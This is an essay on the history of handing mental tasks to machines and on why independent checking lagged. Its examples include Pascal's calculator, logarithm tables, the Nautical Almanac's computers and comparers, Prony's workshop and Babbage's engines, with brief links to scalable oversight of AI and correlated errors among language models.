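# Which Mental Tasks Societies Handed to Machines, and Why Checking Lagged

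## What it means to hand over a mental task and to check it

For centuries, governments, observatories, insurers, courts and hospitals have handed part of their mental work first to clerks, then to machines, and now to artificial intelligence (AI). The work has ranged from arithmetic to judgments about people and mathematical proof, and each time someone had to decide how much to trust the results.

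This difficulty dates back to the first calculating machines, one of which the French mathematician Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s. In *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, an interview with Gross (2020), the historian of science Lorraine Daston says Pascal suggested that users check the results by hand, which "sort of defeated" the machine's purpose.

Pascal's sales notice, *Machine d'arithmetique* (1645), told readers that people who calculate with a pen must constantly carry and borrow digits, that they make many errors in doing so, and that his machine would spare them the trouble. He said the machine made up for weak memory and the user needed only judgment. In 1649 the crown gave him the sole right to make the machine and repeated his assurance that it was free of all danger of error. Yet Pascal knew that such machines could go wrong. A clockmaker in Rouen had made a copy that was polished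 outside and useless inside, and a local collector still gave it a place in his cabinet. The royal grant therefore required every genuine machine to carry a mark showing that Pascal, or whoever held his rights, had examined it and found no defect. A buyer who wanted more assurance than the maker's word and mark could redo the sum, but that removed most of the reason for using the machine.

AI has brought back the same problem in a harder form. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed studying the problem on tasks where human specialists succeed but lay people and current AI systems, each working alone, fail. On two sets of questions, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did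 substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done by themselves. Such an experiment requires someone who already knows the right answers. When nobody does, evidence about what works has to come from elsewhere, such as the long record of earlier handovers, when people also relied on results they could not or did not want to work out for themselves.

### Delegation, verification and the time between them

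*Delegation* means relying on the output of a person, procedure or machine without redoing the work oneself. A buyer who followed Pascal's advice for every sum was not delegating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines the word more broadly, to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The narrower sense suits the history better, because people often relied on a table or a program long before anyone settled who would answer for its mistakes.

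*Verification* is any procedure that gives grounds, other than the producer's word, for believing that an output is right. The surest grounds come from *ground truth*, the correct answer known without relying on the system being tested. Without ground truth, much depends on whether the check is *independent*, meaning that its errors do not have the same causes as the errors in the work. A *common error* is the same mistake made by several supposedly independent producers. For example, two clerks who copy from the same misprinted table will agree and both be wrong.

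The *verification lag* is the time between general reliance on a delegated task and the first adequate independent check of it. The lag starts when ordinary users routinely act on the output, not when the machine is invented or first sold. Daston notes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018) that Pascal tried to sell his machine "without notable success", so 1645 does not mark general reliance. The lag ends when someone other than the producer applies a check that can catch the kind of error that matters in practice. A method that exists only on paper does not end it. If people were already using an adequate check when general reliance began, the lag is zero.

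Neither date will be exact. Reliance spreads over years, and the date when checking became adequate is even harder to fix, since people usually learn what a check misses when one of the missed errors comes to light. Judgments made in hindsight are therefore biased against systems that failed in public, because equally poor checks can seem adequate on a system that nobody investigated.

### Six ways of checking

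Six ways of checking recur across very different trades. People redo the work, compare the result with another source, test a property the answer must have, wait for the outcome, inspect the process, or prove the result.

Checking a task by redoing it takes as much work as doing it the first time. Gaspard de Prony, the French engineer who organised the calculation of some 200,000 logarithms during the French Revolution, still had his workers do their additions and subtractions in duplicate. Checking only a sample takes less work but leaves the other answers unchecked.

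Comparing a result with another source, such as an older table, takes almost no work if that source already exists. If none exists, somebody has to produce one. For the Nautical Almanac, a British book of astronomical tables for navigators, Daston describes a team of three for each month's figures: a computer (until the mid-twentieth century, a person employed to calculate), an "anti-computer", and a comparer who looked for errors. This check took at least as much labour as the original calculation.

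Testing a property of an answer can take far less work than redoing the task. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (John D. Cook, 2024) gives the example of a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its own rate of change. Solving one may take inspired guesswork, but one can check a proposed solution by putting it back into the equation. Few tests are that decisive. Casting out nines, an old test for arithmetic, compares the remainders that the numbers leave when divided by nine. In 4,567 + 1,238 = 5,805, the two numbers on the left leave remainders of 4 and 5, which add up to 9 and so to a remainder of 0. 5,805 also leaves 0, so the sum passes, but so would the wrong answer 5,850, which has two digits swapped. Pascal's customers could have used this test with a small part of the effort of redoing the sum, but it would have missed every error that was a multiple of nine.

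Waiting for the outcome takes little labour but sometimes a great deal of time. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. People act on the answer in the meantime, and how much this matters depends on whether they can undo what they did. Tomašev and colleagues list this reversibility separately from how hard a task is to verify.

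The effort needed to inspect a process depends more on the process than on any single answer. One examination of a machine's design may cover every sum the machine will ever do. This was the idea behind Pascal's mark, though an inspection by the seller is hardly independent. Watching the process in use takes more work. Daston reports that psychologists who studied the operators of calculating machines on the French railways in 1931 found that each woman had to check her machine "incessantly", along with the slips of paper and the figures she entered. Even a sound process can give a wrong answer if the input is wrong.

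Producing a proof usually takes more work than producing the answer alone, often much more. Once the proof exists in a suitable form, checking it again takes very little work. Anthropic has published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI model Claude took 11 days to write in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Readers can accept the steps without trusting Claude, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement it proves is the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

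A cheap check is worth little if it fails in the same places as the work, and here a small calculation helps. Suppose that two checkers look at the same false claims, and that they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share that both accept as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

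where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Say one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the better checker errs only where the worse one does, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, although neither has become less accurate. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the answers of different language models, it comes to about 2.1%.

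Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance, and more accurate models made more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger overlap, with the models that failed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

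A property test partly avoids this problem because it needs no second opinion. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and an observer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. The test cannot catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because that model is consistent. In the worst case they measured, 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, but an observer relying on contradictions alone could be sure of only 11%.

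### Why some answers are easier to check than to find

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 could try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would succeed at the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The gap widens enormously as the numbers get larger. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list that the company RSA Security published in 1991 as a challenge to codebreakers. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu factored it on September 3, 2026. Trying primes in order would have taken more than $10^{126}$ divisions. Much better methods exist, but even with them the previous record, set on a slightly smaller number by a research team that included UC San Diego's Nadia Heninger, had stood since February 2020. Lu gave very few details of his method,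 and Scientific American called his one remark about it, "good old paper and pencil", dubious. Anyone can still check his answer by dividing RSA-260 by his prime and seeing that nothing is left over.

Computer scientists use NP to mean the class of problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently, and P to mean the class that can be solved efficiently. Inference's *when existence is inefficient* explains that whether the two classes are the same is among the biggest open questions in the field. The common belief that finding a solution is harder than checking one therefore has no general proof.

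Plenty of tasks have no such gap. Wei's essay gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where a full check takes about as much work as the sum. Pascal's customers had the same problem. Other answers are harder to check than to give. When a doctor looks at an X-ray and calls a shadow harmless, the answer contains nothing that helps anyone test it. If the patient falls ill, the later course of the disease may show who was right. If the patient is treated and gets better, the diagnosis may have been correct, or the complaint may have cleared up by itself. If the patient never comes back, the clinic learns nothing. A second doctor costs as much as the first and may have learned the same mistaken rule at the same medical school.

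A claim that a table of logarithms contains an error is easier to check than a claim that it contains none. Whoever reports an error can point to the entry, and one recalculation settles the question. Users mostly need assurance that there are no errors, and for that they must either work through the whole table or take it on trust.

Wei points out, however, that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. A teacher with an answer key can mark a hard problem at a glance, and good test cases make a computer program easier to check in a similar way. But someone has to write the key or the tests first. A long verification lag might therefore mean that no easy check was possible, or only that nobody had a reason to prepare one, and each case would need a different remedy.

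### Did checking really lag?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which checking lags behind automation, and treats that lag as an assumption. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and slow feedback from the world. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

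This pattern may not always hold. Catalini and colleagues themselves observe that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could verify in seconds. If people hand over easily checked tasks first, lags should start short and lengthen only as reliance spreads to tasks that are harder to check. Pascal's advice, if he gave it, was to check before trusting. The historical record may also understate how much checking took place. Daston told Gross that people behind the scenes have always checked and proofread calculations, and triumphal histories of computing have largely left them out, so an account that mentions no checking is weak evidence that there was none.

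The claim that checking lagged is thus a hypothesis, and the following eight cases, from logarithm tables to computer proofs, test it. They include some in which checking kept pace, because famous failures alone would be a poor test. Each case covers what people handed over and why, what check they had at the start, what that check missed, and when an adequate independent check arrived.

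## Logarithm tables and the Nautical Almanac

In the eighteenth century, anyone who had to multiply long numbers could avoid most of the work with a table of logarithms. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. To multiply 24,626 by 38,962, a surveyor looked up their logarithms, 4.3913939 and 4.5906412, added them to get 8.9820351, and used the table to find the number with that logarithm. This gave about 959,478,200, which is correct to seven figures. Someone else had already calculated the logarithms in the table, possibly a century or more earlier.

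Surveyors used logarithm tables in bulk. In 1825 Thomas Colby needed about 250 sets of seven-figure tables for the three companies of sappers and miners with whom he was about to map Ireland, as Campbell-Kelly (1987) recounts in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*.

Navigators delegated even more. A ship's longitude depends on the difference between local time and the time at a fixed place such as Greenwich, because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour. Sailors could get local time from the height of the Sun, but for Greenwich time they needed either a very good watch or the Moon, which moves across the stars by about half a degree an hour and so works as a clock that everyone can see. Suppose an almanac puts the Moon 40° from a certain star at midnight in Greenwich and 41°30′ from it at three in the morning. A navigator whose corrected measurement is 40°30′ knows it is one in the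 morning in Greenwich. If it is nine in the evening on board, the ship is four hours behind Greenwich, so it is 60 degrees west.

The hard part was predicting that angle, which astronomers call a lunar distance. The historian Mary Croarken, in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007), puts the work at over four hours for a navigator starting from scratch and about 30 minutes for one with the British government's Nautical Almanac, which supplied the predictions. The almanac cost six shillings a year, while the John Harrison watch that did the same job cost about £200.

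Nevil Maskelyne, who launched the almanac, had tried the lunar method at sea. His longitude was off by 1½°, while dead reckoning (estimating position from speed and course) gave errors of up to 10°, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?* He took the idea of ready-made tables from the French almanac for 1761.

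A navigator who doubted an entry could recalculate it, but that took the four hours the almanac was meant to save. Even an error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in a lunar distance puts Greenwich time out by about two minutes and longitude out by half a degree, which is 30 nautical miles at the equator. Croarken says that in the worst case one wrong digit could put a ship's position out by 60 miles. The entries therefore had to be checked before the book went to press.

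### Maskelyne's computers and comparers

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and soon had a network of human computers working from home and paid by the piece. Between four and nine people worked on the almanac at a time, and Croarken counts 35 between 1767 and 1811. Many were country clergymen or schoolmasters. A single entry could require 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations, mostly on eight-figure numbers with minutes and seconds counted in sixties. Even a careful worker who made a mistake in only one step in 2,600 would get about one such entry in a hundred wrong.

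Maskelyne sent each month's computer and anti-computer the same reference books and a written set of "computing rules", which he occasionally amended by letter. The computer calculated the Moon's position for noon each day, and the anti-computer calculated it for midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and tested whether the combined figures changed smoothly from one to the next. The computers got the list back only after this test, then filled in the Moon's position for every three hours and worked out the lunar distances. The comparer checked these too, and recalculated a few typical values from scratch in case both computers had been making the same mistake throughout.

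This system involved checking the figures, with little attention to who had produced them. For years Maskelyne's accounts recorded payments to John Edwards, a clergyman in Ludlow. When Edwards died in 1784, it emerged that his wife Mary had been doing the calculations all along. Maskelyne kept giving work to her, and she computed for the almanac for more than 40 years.

### Finding an error by subtraction

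The comparer's test for smoothness relied on differences. Subtract each number in a table from the next one, then do the same with the results, and so on. For many tables the figures soon become constant or nearly so. The cubes are a simple case, since their third differences are always 6 and their fourth differences are therefore always 0. Here is a table of the first eleven cubes in which somebody has written 217 for 6³ instead of 216:

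| Series | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes, with one error | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 217, 343, 512, 729, 1,000, 1,331 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 92, 126, 169, 217, 271, 331 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 31, 34, 43, 48, 54, 60 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 7, 3, 9, 5, 6, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, 0 |

The entry 217 looks plausible in the table, but in the fourth differences its error of 1 produces the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, which is hard to miss. The 6 lines up with the faulty entry and shows the size of the error. An 18 in that position would mean the entry was 3 too large. The comparer took differences six times, after which a single error appears multiplied by 20. This check required only subtraction, not a second calculation of the Moon's place.

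Merging the noon and midnight lists made the test stronger. Suppose the noon computer misread a rule and made every longitude one second too large. That person's list would pass on its own, because equal errors cancel when one entry is subtracted from the next. In the merged list, every other entry would be one second too large, which would make the sixth differences alternately 32 seconds too high and too low. If both computers misread the rule in the same way, the merged list would be smooth, and only the comparer's spot recalculations or a source outside the system could reveal the mistake.

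Differencing is also a poor way to find very small errors. Every entry in a rounded table may be off by up to half a unit in its last digit, and these rounding errors can add up to 8 units in the fourth differences. A mistake of one unit in an entry changes the fourth differences by at most 6, so it can easily go unnoticed.

Many larger mistakes got into print because nobody subtracted each entry from the next. Taylor's famous table of logarithms, published in London in 1792, had six consecutive wrong entries for the sines of angles just above 25°5′. The correct values rise by 45 units in the last place for each second of angle. Somebody forgot to carry a one and then calculated the next five entries from the faulty entry. The printed values must therefore have risen by 35 at the start of the run and by 55 at the end, which a reader with a pencil could have found in a minute.

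The correction appeared in the Nautical Almanac for 1832, forty years after the book. It came from a comparison with a French manuscript whose author had done the same calculations independently but gave up on publishing them after hearing of Taylor's book. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, tells the story in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article for the Edinburgh Review. The comparison exposed nineteen errors in Taylor, eighteen of them mistakes in carrying, the task Pascal had hoped to relieve people of. The list of corrections also contained a misprint. The almanac for 1833 corrected it but introduced another, which required a third correction.

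### Two computers and a coffee house

In 1770 Malachy Hitchens, a Cornish vicar who worked as a comparer, noticed that the tables from two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, were far too similar. They had been copying from each other. Maskelyne dismissed them both and demanded money for the extra work they had caused Hitchens.

Hitchens had grounds for suspicion because two computers who work independently will normally disagree on some entries. If each gets one entry in a hundred wrong, they should differ about 20 times in 1,000 entries, and the chance that they never differ is roughly one in 500 million. A comparer should therefore worry more about finding no discrepancies than about finding a few.

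Keach and Robbins both lived in London, had the same friends and went to the same coffee house. From then on Maskelyne tried to give each month to two people who lived far apart, which Croarken gives as the reason his computers were scattered from Cornwall to the north-east of England. The distance made collusion by post slow, since letters between London and Cambridge took three days in the 1770s, and it added no work for the comparer.

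Keeping the two computers apart did not guard against errors in the astronomical tables they both used. Lardner reports that the astronomer Francis Baily found more than 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables long used to compute the almanac. Maskelyne had two defences against such errors. Each year he compared his almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published corrections where necessary. The French list of errors was usually longer. Astronomers could also measure the Moon's position directly, and they replaced the lunar tables repeatedly, with major improvements in 1780, 1806 and 1812.

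Croarken writes that comparing repeated calculations is not the best way to find errors, but that it worked well for Maskelyne, and the almanac had an excellent reputation for accuracy in his lifetime. His use of other checks also helped.

### One table, copied for two centuries

No one oversaw the checking of logarithm tables as Maskelyne did for the Nautical Almanac. Henry Briggs published the first great table in London in 1624, and the Dutchman Adriaan Vlacq completed it at Gouda in 1628, giving the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 100,000 to ten decimal places. Campbell-Kelly writes that every table published for most of the next 300 years derived from these two. Because logarithms never change, publishers could copy earlier tables instead of calculating new ones.

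The two logarithms in the surveyor's multiplication above were wrong in most of the tables on sale before 1790. Those tables gave 4.3913940 and 4.5906413, each one unit too high in the last place, which makes the product about 959,478,600. The error is about one part in two million, or three inches in a hundred miles.

Charles Babbage, the mathematician now best known for designing calculating engines, found these errors and four more while preparing the table that Colby wanted. In his 1827 notice, which Roegel (2012) reprints in *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)*, he traced all six to Vlacq. Two of them arose together during printing. The logarithms of 57,628 and 57,629 should have ended in 35475 and 10836, but a 4 and an 8 fell out of the type and the printers swapped them when putting them back, which made the endings 35875 and 10436. Later publishers who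 shortened the table to seven places dropped the misplaced digits but still got the seventh digit wrong in both entries, because they had used those digits to round it. Calculating the logarithms twice would not have prevented these two errors, because the original calculation was correct.

Lardner overstated the case when he told his readers that thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 all contained these six errors. Babbage's list shows that Taylor's table and three editions of Charles Hutton's had the first two entries right and repeated only the other four errors. Even so, the last of the thirteen still reproduced a printer's accident 194 years after it happened.

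Babbage also looked at a Chinese table in the library of the Royal Society, which showed no sign of a European source, and found the same six errors. He concluded that its makers had copied Vlacq. Much like Hitchens, he reasoned that correct entries agree because they are correct, but two people are unlikely to make the same six mistakes unless one has copied from the other. He was right. *Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (Roegel, 2012) dates the Chinese edition to around 1721, gives Jesuit missionaries as its probable makers, and notes that Georg Vega, who published a ten-place table in Leipzig, named its source in print in 1794, before Babbage did.

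Babbage had the proofs of his own logarithm table read nine times against older tables, and this checking introduced an error into one entry. The logarithm of 24,626 was correct after the first three readings, because the readers had used copies corrected from Vega. In the next three, a different group happened to use uncorrected copies, saw a disagreement, and changed the right figure to the wrong one. By the time the seventh and eighth readings exposed the mistake, the printer had cast the pages as solid metal plates. The Astronomical Society's summary, as Roegel transcribes it, repeats the wrong value in its list of correct logarithms.

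Babbage did better when he went outside this family of tables. In 93 cases, ten decimal places were not enough to decide which way to round the seventh. He had many of these worked out to fifteen figures and consulted Prony's manuscript tables in Paris, which had been calculated from scratch. In two of the 93 cases, the digits after the seventh were 49999 or 50000, so close to the halfway point that even eleven places might give the wrong rounding. Roegel, who recalculated the whole table by computer with two different programs, also found exactly two such cases.

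Vega's large table did not cover the last 8,000 entries, those above 100,000, so for the fourth reading the readers used the table of the Frenchman Jean-François Callet. The printer had set Babbage's pages from that same book, so the readers were comparing a copy with its original. Campbell-Kelly reports that twentieth-century bibliographers compared this part with a modern table and found two serious errors and 450 wrong last digits.

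### Wrong answers that agreed

People can also make the same mistake without copying. The Astronomical Society had two people separately compute a catalogue of stars, and W. S. Stratford, later head of the Nautical Almanac, carefully compared their results. Both had the same wrong position for the star chi Cephei, identical in every figure, and Stratford passed it. Baily later noticed something odd about the entry and recalculated it, but got the same wrong answer. He discovered by accident, when he went through the work a second time, that he had repeated the others' slip.

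Lardner, who took the story from Baily, adds that Prony had several times received the same wrong number from three or more of his computers. Neither case comes with an explanation. The corrections to Taylor suggest one kind of cause, since the errors there were heavily concentrated in carrying. If some steps in a calculation trip up most people, the errors of two people in separate towns are less independent than they seem.

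When errors are rare, most of those that get past a double check are ones that both human computers made in the same way, even if they share few errors. Suppose each computer gets 1% of entries wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the entries, or 1 in 10,000, and the comparer will catch most of those because two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same number. But if one error in ten is of a kind that both people make, they will make the same error on 0.1 × 0.01 of the entries, or 1 in 1,000, and the comparer will catch none of these. In a table of 100,000 entries, that means about 100 undetected errors instead of at most 10. A third computer would remove nearly all the remaining unrelated errors, but none of the 100 if the shared mistake is one that everybody makes.

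Copying is the extreme case, in which the tables share all their errors. Thirteen logarithm tables derived from Vlacq's are no better evidence that an entry is correct than Vlacq's table alone, unless someone has recalculated the entry.

Lardner advised having the two computers use different methods, so that the same step would not cause both to make mistakes. Neither Stratford's comparison nor Baily's first attempt used different methods.

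### How bad were the tables?

Lardner's article promoted Babbage's calculating engine, so he had a reason to make the tables look bad. Its most quoted figure is the more than 3,700 errors he counted in forty volumes of tables, picked at random from a private collection. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, objects that these were published errata, which the publishers had already acknowledged, and that Lardner ignored how tables improved over decades of use as people found and corrected their faults. Swade traces the emphasis on errors to a lecture tour in early 1834, when Lardner's hosts thought the mathematics of the engine too hard for their audiences and he sensationalized the errors instead. Leading experts, among them the astronomer George Biddell Airy, rejected the engines as an aid to table making, and the Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* notes that specialists disagreed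 about whether errors in tables were a serious problem.

Swade is right about the 3,700 errors, which average about 93 a volume. Each one is evidence that somebody had checked. Lardner argued that every error found implied many that had been missed, but he had no way of knowing how many. His sample was also unusual, because it was almost certainly Babbage's own collection, which included many rare old books. The count is therefore weak evidence about the tables that a working surveyor would have bought in 1834.

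Some of Lardner's other evidence is harder to dismiss. One person found more than a thousand errors in the first edition of the permanent tables that navigators needed alongside the almanac. Another official set of tables, for correcting observed lunar distances, came with seven large pages of errata listing over 1,100 mistakes. The care Maskelyne took over the almanac evidently did not extend to everything sailors used with it.

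The best test of whether tables improved through use came from Edward Sang, a Scottish mathematician who spent decades calculating logarithms from scratch because he did not want to depend on the old ones. In *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (Sang, 1874), he compared his results with Vlacq's for the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000 and found 42 errors that had gone unnoticed for nearly 250 years. Two were misprints. The other forty were in the tenth and last decimal place, and Vega had copied all of them into his table, which many people took for a thorough revision. Six could have been found without any new calculation. For example, the logarithm of 22,200 must have the same decimals as that of 2,220, which Vlacq had given correctly earlier in the same book.

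Sang's errors fit Swade's account better than they may seem to. A mistake in the tenth place makes no difference to someone working to seven, unless it happens to change the rounding, which is rare, so nobody would have noticed it in ordinary use. People correct the errors that spoil their results, so those left after two centuries are mostly too small to matter, except to someone who needs all ten places or wants to build a larger table from the old one.

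However, people using the tables did miss some errors in the seventh place. In 1872 Sang offered a free copy of his new table to anyone who could find a mistake in it. A reader in Milwaukee pointed out a wrong last digit in the logarithm of 52,943. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, Sang traced the error to another of Vlacq's misprints, again an 8 in place of a 4. The same error was in the tables of Sherwin, Taylor, Callet and Hutton, and in Babbage's table despite the nine readings.

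News of corrections also spread poorly. One of the two serious errors in Babbage's last 8,000 entries was in the logarithm of 102,467. The notices Roegel collected show that it was announced in print as a discovery in 1845, 1854 and 1863.

The verification lag therefore depended on the table. It was close to zero for the Nautical Almanac, because Maskelyne had two computers, a comparer and the difference test from the start, and could check the results against a rival almanac and the sky. Sang could still write in 1874 that nobody had verified Vlacq's logarithm tables as a whole, so their lag was more than two centuries if the standard is a table correct to its last digit. The lag was much shorter if only errors that mattered to a surveyor count, though its end is hard to date because the corrections came one at a time and some publishers ignored them.

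The difference arose largely because the almanac needed new figures every year, the government paid for them, and one man was responsible for the result. A publisher of logarithms could copy an old table for nothing, while a rival who recalculated it would work for years on figures that few buyers could tell from a copy. Sang thought that only public money would change this, and pointed to the Nautical Almanac as the model. The difficulty of checking had little to do with the difference, since differencing works on logarithms as well as on the Moon's positions, and comparing 22,200 with 2,220 takes a few seconds.

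## Calculating machines from Prony's workshop to the office

Eighty years before Sang asked for public money to recalculate the logarithms, the French revolutionary government paid for the same work. Its metric reform divided the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, so surveyors needed new trigonometric tables. The government gave the task to Prony, who became head of the national land survey in 1791. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled in 1824 that he was ordered to make the greatest monument to calculation "that had ever been executed or even conceived". The tables were to include the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000, twice as far as Vlacq had gone, to at least 14 decimal places. Prony realized that he would not live long enough to finish them with Briggs's methods.

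### Logarithms made like pins

In a second-hand bookshop, Prony happened to open Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour, which describes a pin factory where each worker repeats one small step. He decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and filled in the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty people, who needed only to add and subtract, filled in the 99 lines below.

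Maskelyne's comparers had used differences to find errors in a finished table. Prony's workers used them to build one. With cubes as a simple example, the second group would supply the first line here and the third group would do the rest:

| Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |

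The last column never changes. Every other number is the sum of the number above it and that number's right-hand neighbour, so 64 is 27 + 37. Nobody has to multiply or even know what a cube is. Logarithms take the same kind of work, but they need more columns and some rounding because their differences never become exactly constant.

Mistakes spread quickly in such a table. If someone writes 13 instead of 12 in the top line, the cubes lower down are wrong by 1, then 3, then 6, and by the hundredth line they are wrong by 4,851. This also makes a sheet easy to check, because its last line must lead into the top line of the next sheet, which the second group had calculated separately. Prony said he had also prepared quick but rigorous checks in advance, in addition to the duplicate calculations, but he did not describe them.

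His speech made the workshop sound faster than it can have been. If seventy people had each done 900 additions a day, as he claimed, they would have produced all 2.3 million numbers twice in about 75 working days. But Roegel's *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011) dates the calculations from 1793 to mid-1796. Roegel also cites a 1795 report by the astronomer Johann Bode that Prony's 15 computers obtained 600 results a day. At that rate, the roughly 420,000 sines and logarithms on Prony's list would take 700 working days, which fits the dates much better, although Bode may have counted only part of the staff. After examining the manuscripts, Roegel concluded that the work was far more complicated than the legend suggests, and that Prony had left much about the simple additions unspecified.

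When a minister wanted a portable edition of the large tables, Prony expected that copyists would make mistakes if they took the figures from them. He had his workers calculate the smaller tables afresh, in duplicate. Calculation had become so quick that they finished in nine days.

The full tables were never published, so few people relied on them directly, and *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) treats them as a white elephant. The seventeen manuscript volumes were most useful for checking other tables. For example, the astronomer Delambre compared Borda's tables with them before Borda's were published.

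In the best-known remark about the project, Prony said that the third group's sheets with the fewest errors came mostly from those with "the most limited intelligence", whose existence was, so to speak, automatic. He gave no counts. Even if he was right, these people worked from top lines that the more skilled second group had prepared, so their accuracy was partly that group's achievement.

### Calculating by steam

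Babbage often repeated Prony's remark and concluded from it that if people could add reliably without thinking, a machine could too. In 1821 he and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two human computers' results for the Astronomical Society. Swade relates that as the discrepancies mounted, Babbage wished to God that the calculations "had been executed by steam". *History of Babbage's First Difference Engine* describes how he persuaded Sir Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, that his machine would make accurate tables "as cheap as potatoes".

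Daston thinks the seven or eight people in the middle tier, who broke a formula down into steps that required no understanding, mattered most for the later history. Babbage's machine would have replaced the seventy or eighty people below them, but somebody would still have had to work out the starting numbers.

The Difference Engine was to have one column of numbered wheels for the entry in the table and one for each of its differences. Turning a handle would add each column to its neighbour, as in the table of cubes, and the engine would then press the result into a mould for casting a printing plate. Collier and MacLachlan, in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, quote Babbage's promise of 1822 that there would be no "possibility of error in any printed copy". That promise went well beyond Maskelyne's system, in which the comparer could catch errors only before the figures went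 to the printer. With the engine, no clerk could miscopy a number and no loose type could fall out, as Vlacq's 4 and 8 had done.

Babbage recognized that a machine could make errors, so he built a safeguard into the engine he designed in the late 1840s. At set points in the cycle, a metal wedge slid between the teeth of each wheel. If the wheel was slightly out of position, the wedge nudged it back. If it was more than 2¼ degrees out, the wedge struck a tooth and the engine jammed. He boasted that it would "calculate rightly or not at all". But the wedge could only ensure that a wheel stood at a whole digit, even if it was the wrong one. An operator who set the wrong starting numbers would have got a printed table of wrong answers. Such errors could be caught in the same way as on Prony's sheets, by calculating the last entry separately.

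Work on the first engine stopped in 1833, when Babbage quarrelled with his engineer over money. In 1842 the government asked Airy, by then Astronomer Royal, whether the project deserved more support. He called the machine useless, in a reply reproduced in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016). He wrote that it could only add and subtract in one particular way, and that "Scarcely a figure of the Nautical Almanac could be computed by it." It would help with new tables of logarithms and the like, but he said these were needed less than once in fifty years, and human computers would still have to do the difficult part. Nils Selander in Sweden and Urbain Le Verrier in France also denied that such engines would help make tables.

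Baily had argued the opposite in 1823. He wrote that every kind of astronomical table could be made by repeatedly adding constant quantities and then applying corrections, which the engine could also supply. Whether the engine would have been useful depended on how the work was organised. Maskelyne's computers had needed a dozen look-ups in other tables for a single entry, and an adding engine would have done little for them. It would have suited an office that calculated a few positions in full and filled in those between by differences. Airy knew the existing routine well and seems not to have considered changing it. In 1881, at a meeting where William Thomson was describing a machine that broke tidal curves down into their components, Airy also doubted that any mechanism could do this more easily than pen and paper.

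The Science Museum in London finished building Babbage's second engine, including the printing apparatus, in 2002.

### Machines in the insurance office

Offices bought a much simpler machine, the arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820. It did one sum at a time, and the operator had to enter the numbers and write down the answer. Daston reports only 500 sales between 1821 and 1865, but by 1910 some 18,000 were in use around the world. People therefore didn't generally rely on calculating machines until the 1870s at the earliest, more than two centuries after Pascal's machine.

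Insurance companies, the main buyers of the arithmometer, complained that it often broke down and took considerable dexterity to operate. People often checked the results of calculating machines by hand, as Pascal is supposed to have advised, until better design and precision manufacture made this largely unnecessary in the 1920s. The unreliability of the early machines thus made people somewhat less likely to trust them too much.

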